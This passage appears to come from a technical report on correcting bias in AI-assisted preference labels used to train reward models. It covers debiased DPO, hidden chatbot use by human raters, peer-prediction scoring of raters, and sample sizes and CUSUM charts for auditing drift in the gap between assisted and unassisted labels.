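where a λ of 0 ignores the assisted labels and a λ of 1 gives the ordinary correction. The best value depends on how closely the two labels on a pair follow each other. With 16% disagreement it is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 61.3% and a standard error of 1.7 points. With 27% disagreement it is about 0.42, and the standard error is 2.0 points, so the assisted labels still help a little.

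Another remedy is to replace the single assisted label with a less noisy estimate of how the whole pool of raters would vote. In *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, Liu and Wang (2019) made such an estimate for crowdworkers without asking them all. They trained a model to imitate each worker, used the imitations as a first estimate, and corrected it with real labels from a random sample of workers. The estimate is right on average even if the imitations are poor, and good imitations make it more precise. If each worker always gives the same answer to the same item, imitations that are right 90% of the time can cut the sampling variance by about a factor of ten.

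### The correction inside a training loss

A reward model needs more than one corrected rate, because the gap may differ between code and chat or between short and long responses. The same subtraction can be applied to the loss, so that training takes account of these differences. Xia, Xia and colleagues, in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Their method, debiased DPO, combines N cheap AI labels with n pairs that have both an AI label and a human one:

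loss = (1/N) Σ ℓ(AI label) − (1/n) Σ vᵢ [ ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label) ]

The first sum covers the large AI-labelled set and the second covers the doubly labelled pairs. The function ℓ is the usual loss, −log σ(d) for a label that chose response A and −log σ(−d) for one that chose B. In DPO, the score difference d is

d = β ( log[ π(A) / π₀(A) ] − log[ π(B) / π₀(B) ] )

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the chatbot in training and the starting model give to a response, and β is the same kind of penalty as before. With an ordinary reward model, d would be r(x, A) − r(x, B) and the rest of the formula would stay the same. *DeDPO* (2026) uses a similar correction for synthetic labels when training diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

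The bracket in the second sum is 0 when the two labels agree, so only disagreements affect the correction. When the labels disagree, the bracket is −d if the AI chose A and d if it chose B, because log σ(d) − log σ(−d) = d. Each disagreement therefore pushes the score difference towards the human choice.

If assisted raters take the place of the AI, the loss gives the same answer as the subtraction in the 500-pair example. Let b again be the bonus for longer responses. The slope of the loss on the 10,000 assisted labels is σ(b) − 0.70. The 60 disagreements in one direction and 20 in the other add (60 − 20) / 500 = 0.08 to the slope. Training therefore stops where σ(b) = 0.62, at a bonus of 0.49. Without the correction, the bonus would be 0.85.

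The weight vᵢ is a density ratio, which deals with differences between the responses in the two sets:

vᵢ = [ g_AI(A) / g_H(A) ] × [ g_AI(B) / g_H(B) ]

Here g_AI and g_H are a response's probabilities under the models that wrote the responses in the AI-labelled and human-labelled sets. If g_AI is twice g_H for response A and 1.5 times g_H for response B, the pair gets a weight of 3. The formula corrects only for differences in responses, so a difference in prompts needs its own importance weight. If a developer picks the doubly labelled pairs at random from the large set, every weight is 1 and none needs to be estimated.

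In most of their experiments, Xia and colleagues created the AI labels by randomly reversing 40% of a set of trusted labels. They gave the method the trusted label for 20% of the pairs. In a more realistic test, a small language model supplied the AI labels and a larger one stood in for the human raters. The table gives win rates, the share of test prompts on which an automatic judge preferred the trained model's text to a comparison text. Where the researchers tested two levels of output randomness, the table gives results for the lower level.

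| Task | DPO on pooled labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on trusted labels for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from two models | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

On summaries and dialogue with randomly reversed labels, debiased DPO closed about 90% of the gap between pooling the labels and having trusted labels for every pair. With labels from two real models, it closed about 60%. The 60% figure is a better guide to assisted raters because random reversals weaken every preference without favouring any kind of response, whereas an assistant may consistently push raters towards long or confident answers.

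The comparison also does not include a model trained only on the trusted 20% of labels. In the calculation for a single rate, 40% disagreement is well above the point where using the trusted labels alone becomes more precise than the full correction. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore come simply from relying more on the trusted labels.

Results from a second method in the paper fit this suspicion. Debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO) estimates preference probabilities directly, without the Bradley–Terry formula. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, compared with 85.3% when every label was trusted. Giving extra weight to the trusted labels raised it to 77.6%. In theory, DIPO's advantage is that errors in the preference model and in the density ratio largely multiply, so two errors of 10% contribute about 1%.

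Xia and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss in performance for debiased DPO. One term in the bound grows with the square root of ν/n, where ν is the rate of disagreement between AI and human labels and n is the number of pairs labelled by both. If disagreement rises from 10% to 40%, the developer needs four times as many doubly labelled pairs to keep this term the same.

Driss et al. and Xia et al. both studied AI labels, which cost very little to add to a pair that a person has already judged. An assisted label takes another person's time, so the correction requires paying for pairs labelled both with and without assistance. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per label that Liu et al. reported for Skywork-Reward-V2, adding an unassisted label to 500 assisted pairs would cost $50 to $350. Doing this for each of 20 kinds of prompt would cost $1,000 to $7,000.

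A cheaper design, which still needs testing, would follow Liu and Wang's use of imitations. The developer could train a model on assisted labels, have it predict an assisted judgement for other pairs, and correct those predictions with unassisted labels, so nobody would have to judge the same pair twice. The model must not have trained on any of the pairs used for prediction or correction. Otherwise, its predictions could be more accurate on the large set than on the unassisted one, which would make the correction wrong.

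### When the correction fails

The correction moves the labels towards the unassisted raters' judgement, including any faults in it. Suppose these raters come from a different pool and choose the longer response 5 percentage points less often than the assisted raters would if they worked alone. The correction then puts the rate of choosing the longer response at 62% when it should be 67%, and more assisted labels will only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. An unrepresentative sample of pairs can also cause errors. If a manager chooses 500 difficult pairs for a second label, the gap between assisted and unassisted labels may be 8 points on those pairs when the average over all pairs is 2. Assigning both raters and pairs at random prevents these errors.

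Like the conditional model, the correction needs examples of each kind of pair that both assisted and unassisted raters have labelled. If a kind of pair has none, the gap between assisted and unassisted labels is unknown for that kind, although a model trained with the corrected loss will still score those pairs. Xia and colleagues exclude such cases from their proofs by assuming that the density ratios are bounded.

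Poor coverage can be almost as damaging as no coverage. Suppose chat makes up 70% of the target mix but only 25 of the 500 doubly labelled pairs. Each chat pair gets a weight of 14, and the whole set has an effective sample size of about 51. A few unusual raters could determine most of the correction. Density ratios can be much more extreme than these weights, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words. If each of 200 words is 5% more likely under one model than the other, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000.

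Developers often cap such weights, but this brings back some of the bias. Liu and Wang give a formula for how much. A label with a 0.5% chance of selection needs a weight of 200 to represent the others like it. A cap of 20 gives it only a tenth of that weight, so 90% of the gap on those labels remains.

A small calibration set is also easy to overfit. When Driss and colleagues trained on all 155,577 human labels with the expert-level prompts as their target, the first few weight updates lowered the test loss, but later ones improved the fit to the 3,000 trusted pairs while worsening it on new pairs. They saw signs of the same problem with the mixture of human and Gemini labels. The text-based formula has 4,609 parameters, more than nine for each pair in a calibration set of 500. A developer with so few pairs should learn only a few weights, such as one for each form of help.

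Another weakness of the corrected loss is that it has no lower limit, whereas ordinary preference losses never fall below 0. Each disagreement in the doubly labelled set adds a term proportional to d, which can become arbitrarily negative. If a large network learns to recognise one of these pairs, it can keep lowering the loss by making that pair's score difference more extreme, without improving its predictions on any other pair. Xia and colleagues' proof assumes bounded scores, so a practical version should limit the scores or penalise large ones.

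Stopping training early also helps, but the developer needs separate labels to decide when to stop. Driss and colleagues used 100 comparisons for this and kept them apart from the trusted set and the test set. The developer also has to keep the unassisted labels used for auditing out of all these steps, because a reward model fitted to them would seem to match unassisted judgement better than it does.

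## What if labels recorded as unassisted were made with AI help?

An entry of "none" in the assistance record usually means only that the project did not supply an assistant. The rater may still have pasted both responses into a chatbot. A rater who looks up a fact may also read an AI summary in the search results and honestly report no AI help. Help can also carry over from earlier items. After an assistant has flagged invented citations on ten pairs, the rater may look for them on the eleventh, which the database correctly lists as unassisted. Nobody seems to have measured how often search summaries or carry-over affect labels, so the evidence below concerns chatbots.

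Raters who use a chatbot often have good reason to hide it. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their work for using AI. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the contractors rated ChatGPT's answers, and Mercor, a firm that supplies some of them, immediately removes anyone it catches using AI. Raters who use AI under such a rule are unlikely to record it. Some of them still make their own judgements. In HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a summary of a New Scientist report, one worker says she began by using AI to check her work against the project's guidelines.

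### How common hidden help is

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed language-model use in their data. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who had probably run more studies and may have been better at spotting it. Most of the 44 had expected the problem and taken precautions, usually warnings or attention checks. The survey didn't measure the share of answers affected, and researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond.

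The signs these researchers relied on most were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, but a choice between A and B has no writing style. Speed may not help either, because suspected AI users in an experiment reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) were, if anything, slower than other participants.

The most direct count comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the donated chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, to 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer at least once for 68% of the workers, but in only 1% of submissions. About half of those submissions involved fixed-format answers such as choices or ratings, which are the closest to preference labels.

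The 1% figure doesn't count the use of other chatbots, which three quarters of these workers also used. But the study excluded people who seldom use ChatGPT, which probably raised the figure. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, so the rate in a labelling project with skilled raters could well exceed 1%.

Rates of suspected AI use vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or who admitted using AI. In the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdsourcing site. None of those flagged on Prolific admitted using AI, even though they were told that the answer would not affect their pay. A developer therefore cannot correct the records just by asking raters. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*,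 keystroke data from 928 Prolific participants in 2025 suggested that about 9% had used AI or otherwise outsourced their answers.

Sometimes an AI produces a label without any human involvement, and the label is recorded as human. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 providers as possibly automated, compared with about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which outside researchers cannot test.

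Many papers still cite an older, higher estimate from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise scientific abstracts. Neither this study of a writing task nor the newer studies measured AI use in preference labelling, so a developer has to estimate the rate for each project.

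### What hidden help does to the measured gap

Let h be the share of supposedly unassisted labels that had AI help. If hidden help has the same effect as declared help, then

observed unassisted rate = (1 − h) p_U + h p_A

observed gap = (1 − h) (p_A − p_U)

where p_U and p_A are the true unassisted and assisted rates. Suppose raters choose the longer response 60% of the time alone and 70% of the time with help, and h is 30%. The supposedly unassisted labels then show 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 70% = 63%, and the observed gap is 7 points instead of 10. A smaller gap also takes more labels to detect:

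| Share of "unassisted" labels with hidden help | Observed gap (true gap 10 points) | Labels needed to detect it, relative to a correct record |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 points | 1.02 times |
| 9% | 9.1 points | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 7.0 points | 2 times |
| 84% | 1.6 points | 39 times |

Simulations in the keystroke study gave similar figures. At the level of cheating the study found, observed effects shrank by 10% and required sample sizes grew by up to 30%.

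Labels wrongly recorded as assisted shrink the observed gap further. If h is the share of labels recorded as unassisted that were made with AI help, and g is the share recorded as assisted that came from raters who never opened the assistant, the observed gap is (1 − h − g) times the true gap. With h at 30% and g at 10%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.

To estimate h, a developer could send a random sample of pairs to raters who work under supervision, for instance on a computer that blocks AI tools. Suppose they choose the longer response 60% of the time, while the ordinary unassisted labels show 63% and the assisted labels 70%. Then

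h = (63 − 60) / (70 − 60) = 0.30

This estimate of h is rough. With 1,000 supervised labels, its standard error would be about 11 percentage points even if the other two rates were exact. The developer can already measure the true gap on the pairs that the supervised labels cover, so h is mainly useful for other kinds of prompt. For those, the developer can estimate the true gap by dividing the observed gap by 1 − h, provided that raters use chatbots about as often as they do on the prompts used to estimate h.

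The sample also needs to include many workers. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of assisted submissions. A random sample of 20 workers would include none of those 21 about a third of the time.

The assumption that hidden and declared help have the same effect may well be false. A project's assistant might show only quotations, while a rater who secretly opens a chatbot probably asks which response is better. If hidden help raised the rate by 20 points instead of 10, the rate in the unassisted labels would be 66%, and the formula would give 60% for h. If the chatbot's advice favored short answers and lowered the rate by 10 points, the rate in those labels would be 57%. The observed gap would be 13 points, larger than the true one, and the formula would give an impossible −30% for h. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which AI assistance on 4.4%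 of responses inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points.

### Effects on the other methods

When undeclared AI help has the same effect on labels as declared help, methods that rely on the record of who had help tend to understate that effect. In the earlier five-rater example, unassisted raters matched the assistant's suggestion on 65% of pairs. If 30% of their labels were secretly copied from the assistant, they would match it on 75.5%, and the aggregation model's estimate of the copying rate among declared assisted raters would fall from 0.54 to 0.35.

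Hidden copying also makes unassisted raters agree with one another more often, on 67% of pairs instead of 62.5%. From that agreement, an aggregation model would infer that they are right 79% of the time, although people judging alone are right only 75% of the time. Hidden copying also weakens the check for whether the assistant is always right. The check relied on unassisted raters agreeing 8 points more often than they would if the assistant were infallible, and hidden copying cuts that margin to about 4 points.

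The conditional reward model would predict a rate of 63% at its "unassisted" setting instead of the true 60%. The correction that earlier lowered a rate from 70% to 62% would lower it only to 64.4%. An audit could also completely miss a change in the gap between assisted and unassisted rates. If the true gap grew from 10 to 15 points while hidden AI use rose from 10% to 40%, the observed gap would stay at 9 points.

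### Scoring raters without an answer key

Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to find raters who copy a language model, even when the labels are simple choices and nobody knows the right answers. It extends peer prediction, which scores raters by how well their answers predict other raters' answers. Ordinary peer prediction can reward copying because two raters who copy the same model tend to agree.

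The developer therefore has a language model label the same pairs, and compares raters only within groups of pairs that received the same label from the model. For a choice between A and B, a rater's score within a group is

score = P(agreeing with another rater on the same pair) − P(agreeing with that rater across two different pairs)

On pairs where the model chose A, the accuracies from the five-rater example imply that two unassisted raters agree on the same pair 62.5% of the time. Each picks A 65% of the time, so their answers to two different pairs match 54.5% of the time. The score is the difference, 8 points. A rater who always copies the model answers A on all of these pairs, so this rater matches an unassisted rater 65% of the time whether or not they are judging the same pair, and scores 0. A rater who copies half the time scores 4.

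The method guarantees that raters get the highest expected score by reporting their own careful judgement. When raters mix careful answers with copied or random ones, this guarantee holds only if, within each group, careful raters' labels are more strongly related to each other than copied labels are to careful labels or to other copied labels. In the researchers' tests, this condition generally held when the developer used the same model as the copiers.

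A broader, approximate guarantee covers any strategy, including reading the AI's answer and weighing it against one's own. It requires the developer's model to account for nearly all of the correlation between copied labels, and between copied labels and the truth. This condition generally did not hold, even when the developer and the copiers used the same model. That is a serious limit here, because only the broader guarantee covers raters who consult a chatbot and then decide for themselves.

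The next test used the simulated crowds of GPT-4 copiers and careless raters described earlier. On preference labels, the method scored a real person above a simulated cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best alternatives. That rate fell below 77% in only a tenth of trials. On three sets of labels for hateful, offensive or toxic comments, the method beat the next best one by only one or two points. With model labels for only half the items, it still usually beat the version that uses none.

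These results are for simulated raters who copied every answer from a model the developer also had. A developer who does not know which model raters use can compute the score with several candidate models and keep the lowest score. Zhang and colleagues found that older methods such as Dawid–Skene work well when copiers are few or use many different models. They also warn that if the model is much better than people, the remaining agreement among raters may reflect shared mistakes, which the method would reward.

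An 85% success rate would also lead to many false accusations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters copy, and the scores of copiers and honest raters follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 10% of honest raters would flag 95 of them, along with about 29 copiers. Low scores are therefore better for choosing whose work to check than for deciding whom to dismiss.

### A hidden variable or a verified group

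Another option is to treat the true source of each label as a hidden variable. The EM algorithm can then alternate between estimating which labels were made with AI help and updating h, p_U and p_A. This uses all the existing labels and doesn't require knowing the true source of any of them.

A single choice contains almost no information about whether the rater had help. Suppose unassisted raters choose the longer response 60% of the time, assisted raters choose it 70% of the time, and the share of labels made with hidden help, h, is 30%. A vote for the longer response then raises the probability of hidden help from 30% to 33%, and a vote for the shorter one lowers it to 24%. The observed rate in this example, 63%, would fit equally well with an unassisted rate of 63% and no hidden help, or an unassisted rate of 56% and h at 50%.

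Giving each rater a separate h helps with heavy users, because someone who matches a chatbot on nearly all of several hundred pairs stands out. But most use is more occasional. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, only 13.5% of the workers had assistance on at least 2% of their submissions. A person who simply shares the chatbot's tastes would also look like someone copying it. If the model moved such people into the assisted group, it would overestimate the gap, because the remaining "unassisted" raters would differ more from the chatbot than people really do.

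Strict verification avoids these problems by ensuring that a small number of labels really are unassisted. For studies that depend on authentic human judgement, Velutharambath and colleagues suggest laboratory sessions or supervised online work where weaker measures are not enough. One employer in the HuffPost Greece article took random screenshots and caught people with ChatGPT open in another tab, but this method would miss a chatbot on a phone. Supervised raters should also have a search engine without AI summaries and should not have used the project's assistant recently.

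Cheaper deterrents may reduce hidden AI use without ruling it out. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and flagged none of them for AI use, compared with four of the 50 who received no such request. The difference could be due to chance. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) describes a registered trial that will test technical barriers, moral appeals and penalties with about 3,000 participants. The trial runs to the end of 2026.

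The main weakness of a verified group is its size. Ten in-house raters may differ from the ordinary pool for reasons unrelated to AI, and supervision may make people more careful. A better design draws raters at random from the ordinary pool and has many people label a few pairs each. A developer who can afford only one approach should choose verification, because it supplies the unassisted rate, which the hidden-variable model cannot determine alone. Once supervised raters have established that this rate is 60%, only one of the three explanations for the observed 63% remains, and the developer can apply the model to the larger dataset to look for the raters and prompts where hidden help is most common.

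## How can held-out unassisted labels reveal drift in assisted ones?

A developer's correction for the gap between assisted and unassisted labels may become outdated as the assistant is updated and the raters gain practice. To check whether the gap has changed, the developer needs an audit set of unassisted labels that are used for nothing else.

Most of the methods below come from clinical trials, school tests and factories, so they apply to preference labels by analogy.

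### Running the audit

The developer might draw a random sample each month from the response pairs about to go to raters. One assisted and one unassisted rater judge each pair under the same instructions, and the developer compares the two sets of labels. The sample has to be random because a gap measured on pairs that a manager found interesting may not hold for the rest. It also has to be current because the chatbot's responses change during training.

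Jain and colleagues took several precautions that an audit could copy. In each round, they launched all the conditions at the same time. In their main experiment, they spread people from the previous round evenly across the ten separate groups. They also collected new unassisted ratings instead of reusing the earlier ones, because raters' performance might vary with the time of day or week, or change with practice.

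Timing matters because the accuracy of unassisted raters can also change. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. In a public set of image labels, Mou and colleagues found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session. These nine were selected for their decline, so they don't show how common such declines are. Still, these findings are a good reason to have assisted and unassisted raters work the same hours in sessions of similar length.

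The developer should keep the audited pairs out of training, including their assisted labels. Otherwise the reward model may memorise those labels and seem to predict assisted judgement better than it does. At least some of the unassisted raters should work under supervision, because hidden AI use shrinks the measured gap between assisted and unassisted labels.

### Why the calibration set cannot also be the audit set

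In the earlier correction example, the developer measured an 8-point gap on 500 doubly labelled pairs and subtracted it, so the corrected rate on those pairs exactly equals the unassisted rate. The two rates would match even if the true gap were 5 or 11 points, and a sample of this size can't rule out either. The developer can detect the remaining error, or any growth in the gap since the original labels were collected, only by using new pairs.

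An audit set also stops being a fair test once a developer uses it to choose between reward models. Suppose a developer tests ten models on 500 unassisted labels and keeps the best one. If all ten have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are unrelated, the winner will score about 73% by luck. Models trained on similar data make similar errors, which reduces this inflation but does not remove it.

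Held-out assisted labels would not reveal this drift, because a reward model that has learned an assistant's preferences would also do well on other labels made with that assistant. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a similar point about strain among raters, noting that a bias is invisible if the test labels come from the same affected raters as the training labels.

### What to compare

The *net directional gap* is how much more often assisted raters choose a particular kind of response, such as the longer one. In the 500-pair example, the 8-point gap came from 60 disagreements in one direction and 20 in the other. McNemar's test checks whether the disagreements could have split this unevenly by chance. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the statistic as the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum:

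z = (60 − 20) / √(60 + 20) ≈ 4.5

Values beyond 1.96 in either direction are significant at the 5% level. If assistance had no effect on length preference, a split this uneven would occur about once in 100,000 audits.

The *disagreement rate* is the share of pairs on which the two raters differ, here 80 out of 500, or 16%. It can reveal changes that cancel out in the net gap. If the disagreements split 40 to 40, the gap is zero, but the assistant may still be changing many verdicts in both directions. People also disagree without an assistant, so some of the pairs need a second unassisted label for comparison. If two unassisted raters also differ on 16% of pairs, the assistant may not be adding any disagreement.

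Agreement among assisted raters is less useful for detecting drift. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), 18 annotators divided video footage into segments, and those who started from a model's draft produced more similar results. The paper interprets this as convergence on clearer boundaries without a change in meaning. That may be right for video, but when assisted raters agree more on preference pairs, they could be judging better or copying the AI more.

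*Gaps by topic and response feature* reveal effects that cancel in the total. For example, an assistant might push raters towards longer answers by 10 points on code and away from them by 10 points on casual chat. The developer should choose a few such comparisons in advance, because testing 20 topics separately at the 5% level gives about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Splitting the data by topic also makes the samples very small. At 16% disagreement, a topic with 30 pairs would have about five disagreements. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026) note in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* that an exact version of the test cannot reach significance at the 5% level with five disagreements or fewer.

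*Agreement with the assistant* is how often each group of raters chooses the response the assistant suggested, which was used earlier to estimate copying. In that example, the rate was 84% for assisted raters and 65% for unassisted raters, a gap of 19 percentage points. If the gap grows, assisted raters may be copying more, or the assistant may be giving them more persuasive evidence.

The last measure is *reward-model accuracy against each source*, meaning how often the model's higher-scored response is the one that each group chose. When the two raters agree, the model is right about both or wrong about both, so any difference in accuracy comes from their disagreements. Suppose the raters disagree on 16% of pairs and the model sides with the assisted rater on 70% of those. Its accuracy is then

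0.16 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 6.4 points

higher against assisted labels than against unassisted ones. Some difference is normal if the developer trained the model mainly on assisted labels. If it widens over time, the reward model is moving away from unassisted judgement. A developer who tested only against assisted labels could mistake this for progress, much as models scored higher against assisted labels in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*.

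### Gap and drift

A gap is the difference between the two groups in one period, and drift is a change in that gap between periods. Suppose assisted raters choose the longer response 68% of the time in March and unassisted raters choose it 60% of the time. If the September figures are 73% and 65%, both groups have changed, perhaps because the longer responses have improved, but the gap is still 8 points, so there is no drift. If the September figures are 73% and 60%, the gap has grown to 13 points, a drift of 5 points.

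A correction fitted in March will still work in September if the gap between assisted and unassisted labels is stable, even if that gap is large. If the gap is growing, the correction will get steadily worse, even while the gap is small. A gap can also shrink for bad reasons, such as more of the unassisted raters secretly using chatbots.

### How many pairs an audit needs

Two numbers determine the sample size: the gap g that the developer wants to detect and the disagreement rate ψ. *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* (2020), a paper on comparing matched samples, gives a formula that fits this case:

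n = [ ( 1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − g²) ) / g ]²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size g (80% power). With 16% disagreement and a gap of 5 points, n is about 500.

Detecting drift takes more pairs, because the gap in each period has its own sampling error and the variances add. To detect a change of c between two periods, each period needs about

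n = 7.85 × 2ψ / c²

pairs, where 7.85 is the square of the two constants' sum before rounding. This comes to about 1,000 pairs in each period for a 5-point change and about 6,300 for a 2-point change. The last column of the table uses 27% disagreement, roughly the rate among the researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project.

| Size to detect | Gap in one period, 16% disagreement | Change, 16% disagreement (pairs per period) | Change, 27% disagreement (pairs per period) |
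|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 120 | 250 | 420 |
| 5 points | 500 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 3 points | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,700 |
| 2 points | 3,100 | 6,300 | 10,600 |

An audit can detect an effect smaller than the one it was designed for, but the smaller the effect, the more often the audit will miss it. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point about tests of video question-answering systems. It also finds that a 3.0-point difference between two systems that seldom disagreed was more informative than a 3.5-point difference between two that disagreed often. Similarly, an audit detects a gap of a given size more easily on clear-cut pairs, where labels seldom disagree, than on close ones.

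The disagreement rate is hard to know in advance, yet several standard calculations require an assumption about it, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains for comparisons of language models. Schepers and colleagues worked out a way to adjust the sample size partway through a trial comparing two operations for childhood glaucoma. Researchers count how many pairs of results disagree without looking at which operation did better. The adjustment does not raise the false-alarm rate because the new sample size does not depend on the direction of the results.

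In simulations, the method had at least 83% power against a target of 80%, even when the disagreement rate differed from the plan. Looking too early increased the number of pairs needed, from an average of 79 when the first look came after 60 pairs to 96 when it came after 15. A developer who planned for 16% disagreement and found 54 disagreements in the first 200 pairs (27%) would raise the target from 500 pairs to about 850.

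The formulas also assume that every pair provides independent information. If each rater judges m pairs and results from the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the developer must multiply the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) ρ

This is the design effect that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use for groups of raters. With a correlation of 0.05 and 20 pairs per rater, an audit that would otherwise need 1,000 pairs needs 1,950. With five pairs per rater, it needs 1,200, so asking many people for a few labels each is better.

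### Checking repeatedly

If the gap never changes and the tests are independent, a developer who tests for drift every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year. Dividing the significance level by 12 keeps that chance below 5%, but each test then needs about 75% more pairs to keep the same power. Detecting a 5-point change would take about 1,760 pairs in each period instead of 1,000.

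Separate tests also waste information, because several small rises in a row are stronger evidence than any one of them. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, recommends these charts for small shifts and gradual drift. The chart for a rising gap uses

Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k )

where zₜ is the gap in week t minus the baseline gap, divided by the weekly standard error. The sum starts at 0. The constant k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the developer investigates when S exceeds a limit h. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects a shrinking gap.

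In the next example, the baseline gap is 3 points and each week has 250 pairs. At 16% disagreement, the weekly standard error is 2.5 points. The developer sets k at 0.5 and h at 4.

| Week | Measured gap | z | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.2 points | 1.68 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 5.6 points | 1.04 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 7.6 points | 1.84 | 3.06 |
| 5 | 4.4 points | 0.56 | 3.12 |
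| 6 | 7.2 points | 1.68 | 4.30 |

No single week differs significantly from the baseline, but the sum passes 4 in week 6. It last rose above zero in week 2, which is a rough estimate of when the change began.

With these settings, the chart raises a false alarm about once every 168 weeks on average when the gap is stable, and it detects a lasting 2.5-point rise in about 8 weeks. An ordinary control chart, which signals only when a single week is more than three standard errors from the baseline, would take about 44 weeks to detect the same rise. Ordinary charts detect large shifts quickly, as the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* explains, and both charts would detect a 7.5-point jump in about two weeks. Extra rules can make an ordinary chart more sensitive, but JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* warns that they greatly increase false alarms.

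The baseline has to be precise, because any error in it is added to the chart's running total every week. A baseline from 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.3 points, half that of a weekly estimate. If the baseline is wrong by that much, the chart will raise a false alarm about every 27 weeks instead of every 168. Using 4,000 pairs would halve the standard error. The developer also needs a new baseline after deliberately changing the process, because otherwise the chart will keep detecting the known change.

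### Fixed and fresh pairs

A *fixed set* is a group of pairs that new assisted and unassisted raters judge in every period. Because the pairs stay the same, a change in the gap between assisted and unassisted labels must come from the raters, the assistant, the instructions or chance. A *fresh sample* of pairs represents current work, but its gap can change just because the pairs have changed.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests pupils across the US, has long used a similar system to check the people who score written answers. According to NAEP, a second scorer rescores 5% of the current answers in large state samples and 25% in smaller national ones. Scorers also receive a pool of answers from an earlier year, which tests whether scoring standards have changed.

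The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) sets limits for the second comparison. Agreement with the earlier scores should be within 8 percent of the earlier year's agreement between scorers for questions worth two or three points, and within 10 percent for questions worth four to six. Some years have no such comparison because the process changed too much. The 2008 arts test had new scoring procedures, and the 2011 writing test was the first taken on computers. A redesigned rating interface might similarly make old and new preference labels impossible to compare.

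The developer should not choose the fixed pairs by the labels they first received. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that agreement rates and significance tests can mislead when researchers sample old answers by their original scores but ignore this in the analysis. Reweighting corrects the averages but may not make the usual significance tests valid. In a preference audit, a developer might keep only pairs on which the first assisted and unassisted raters agreed, hoping for a clean set. Disagreement on those pairs starts at zero and will rise in the next period even if nothing has changed, because new raters will disagree on some of them.

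Reusing the same pairs also makes drift easier to detect. If the difference between assisted and unassisted labels on a pair has a correlation of 0.3 from one period to the next, detecting a 5-point change takes about 700 pairs instead of 1,000. But a fixed set becomes less useful over time. The chatbot's new responses may no longer resemble the old ones, and a question about the latest phone will have a different answer next year. Raters may also remember pairs, and copies of the set may end up in training data.

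A fixed set and a fresh sample together can separate explanations that either one alone would confuse:

| Gap on fixed pairs | Gap on fresh pairs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes by a similar amount | The raters, assistant or instructions have changed |
| Stable | Changes | The new prompts or responses are different |
| Changes | Stable | The fixed set has aged, or two changes cancel on fresh pairs |
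| Stable | Stable | Any drift is too small for the audit to detect |

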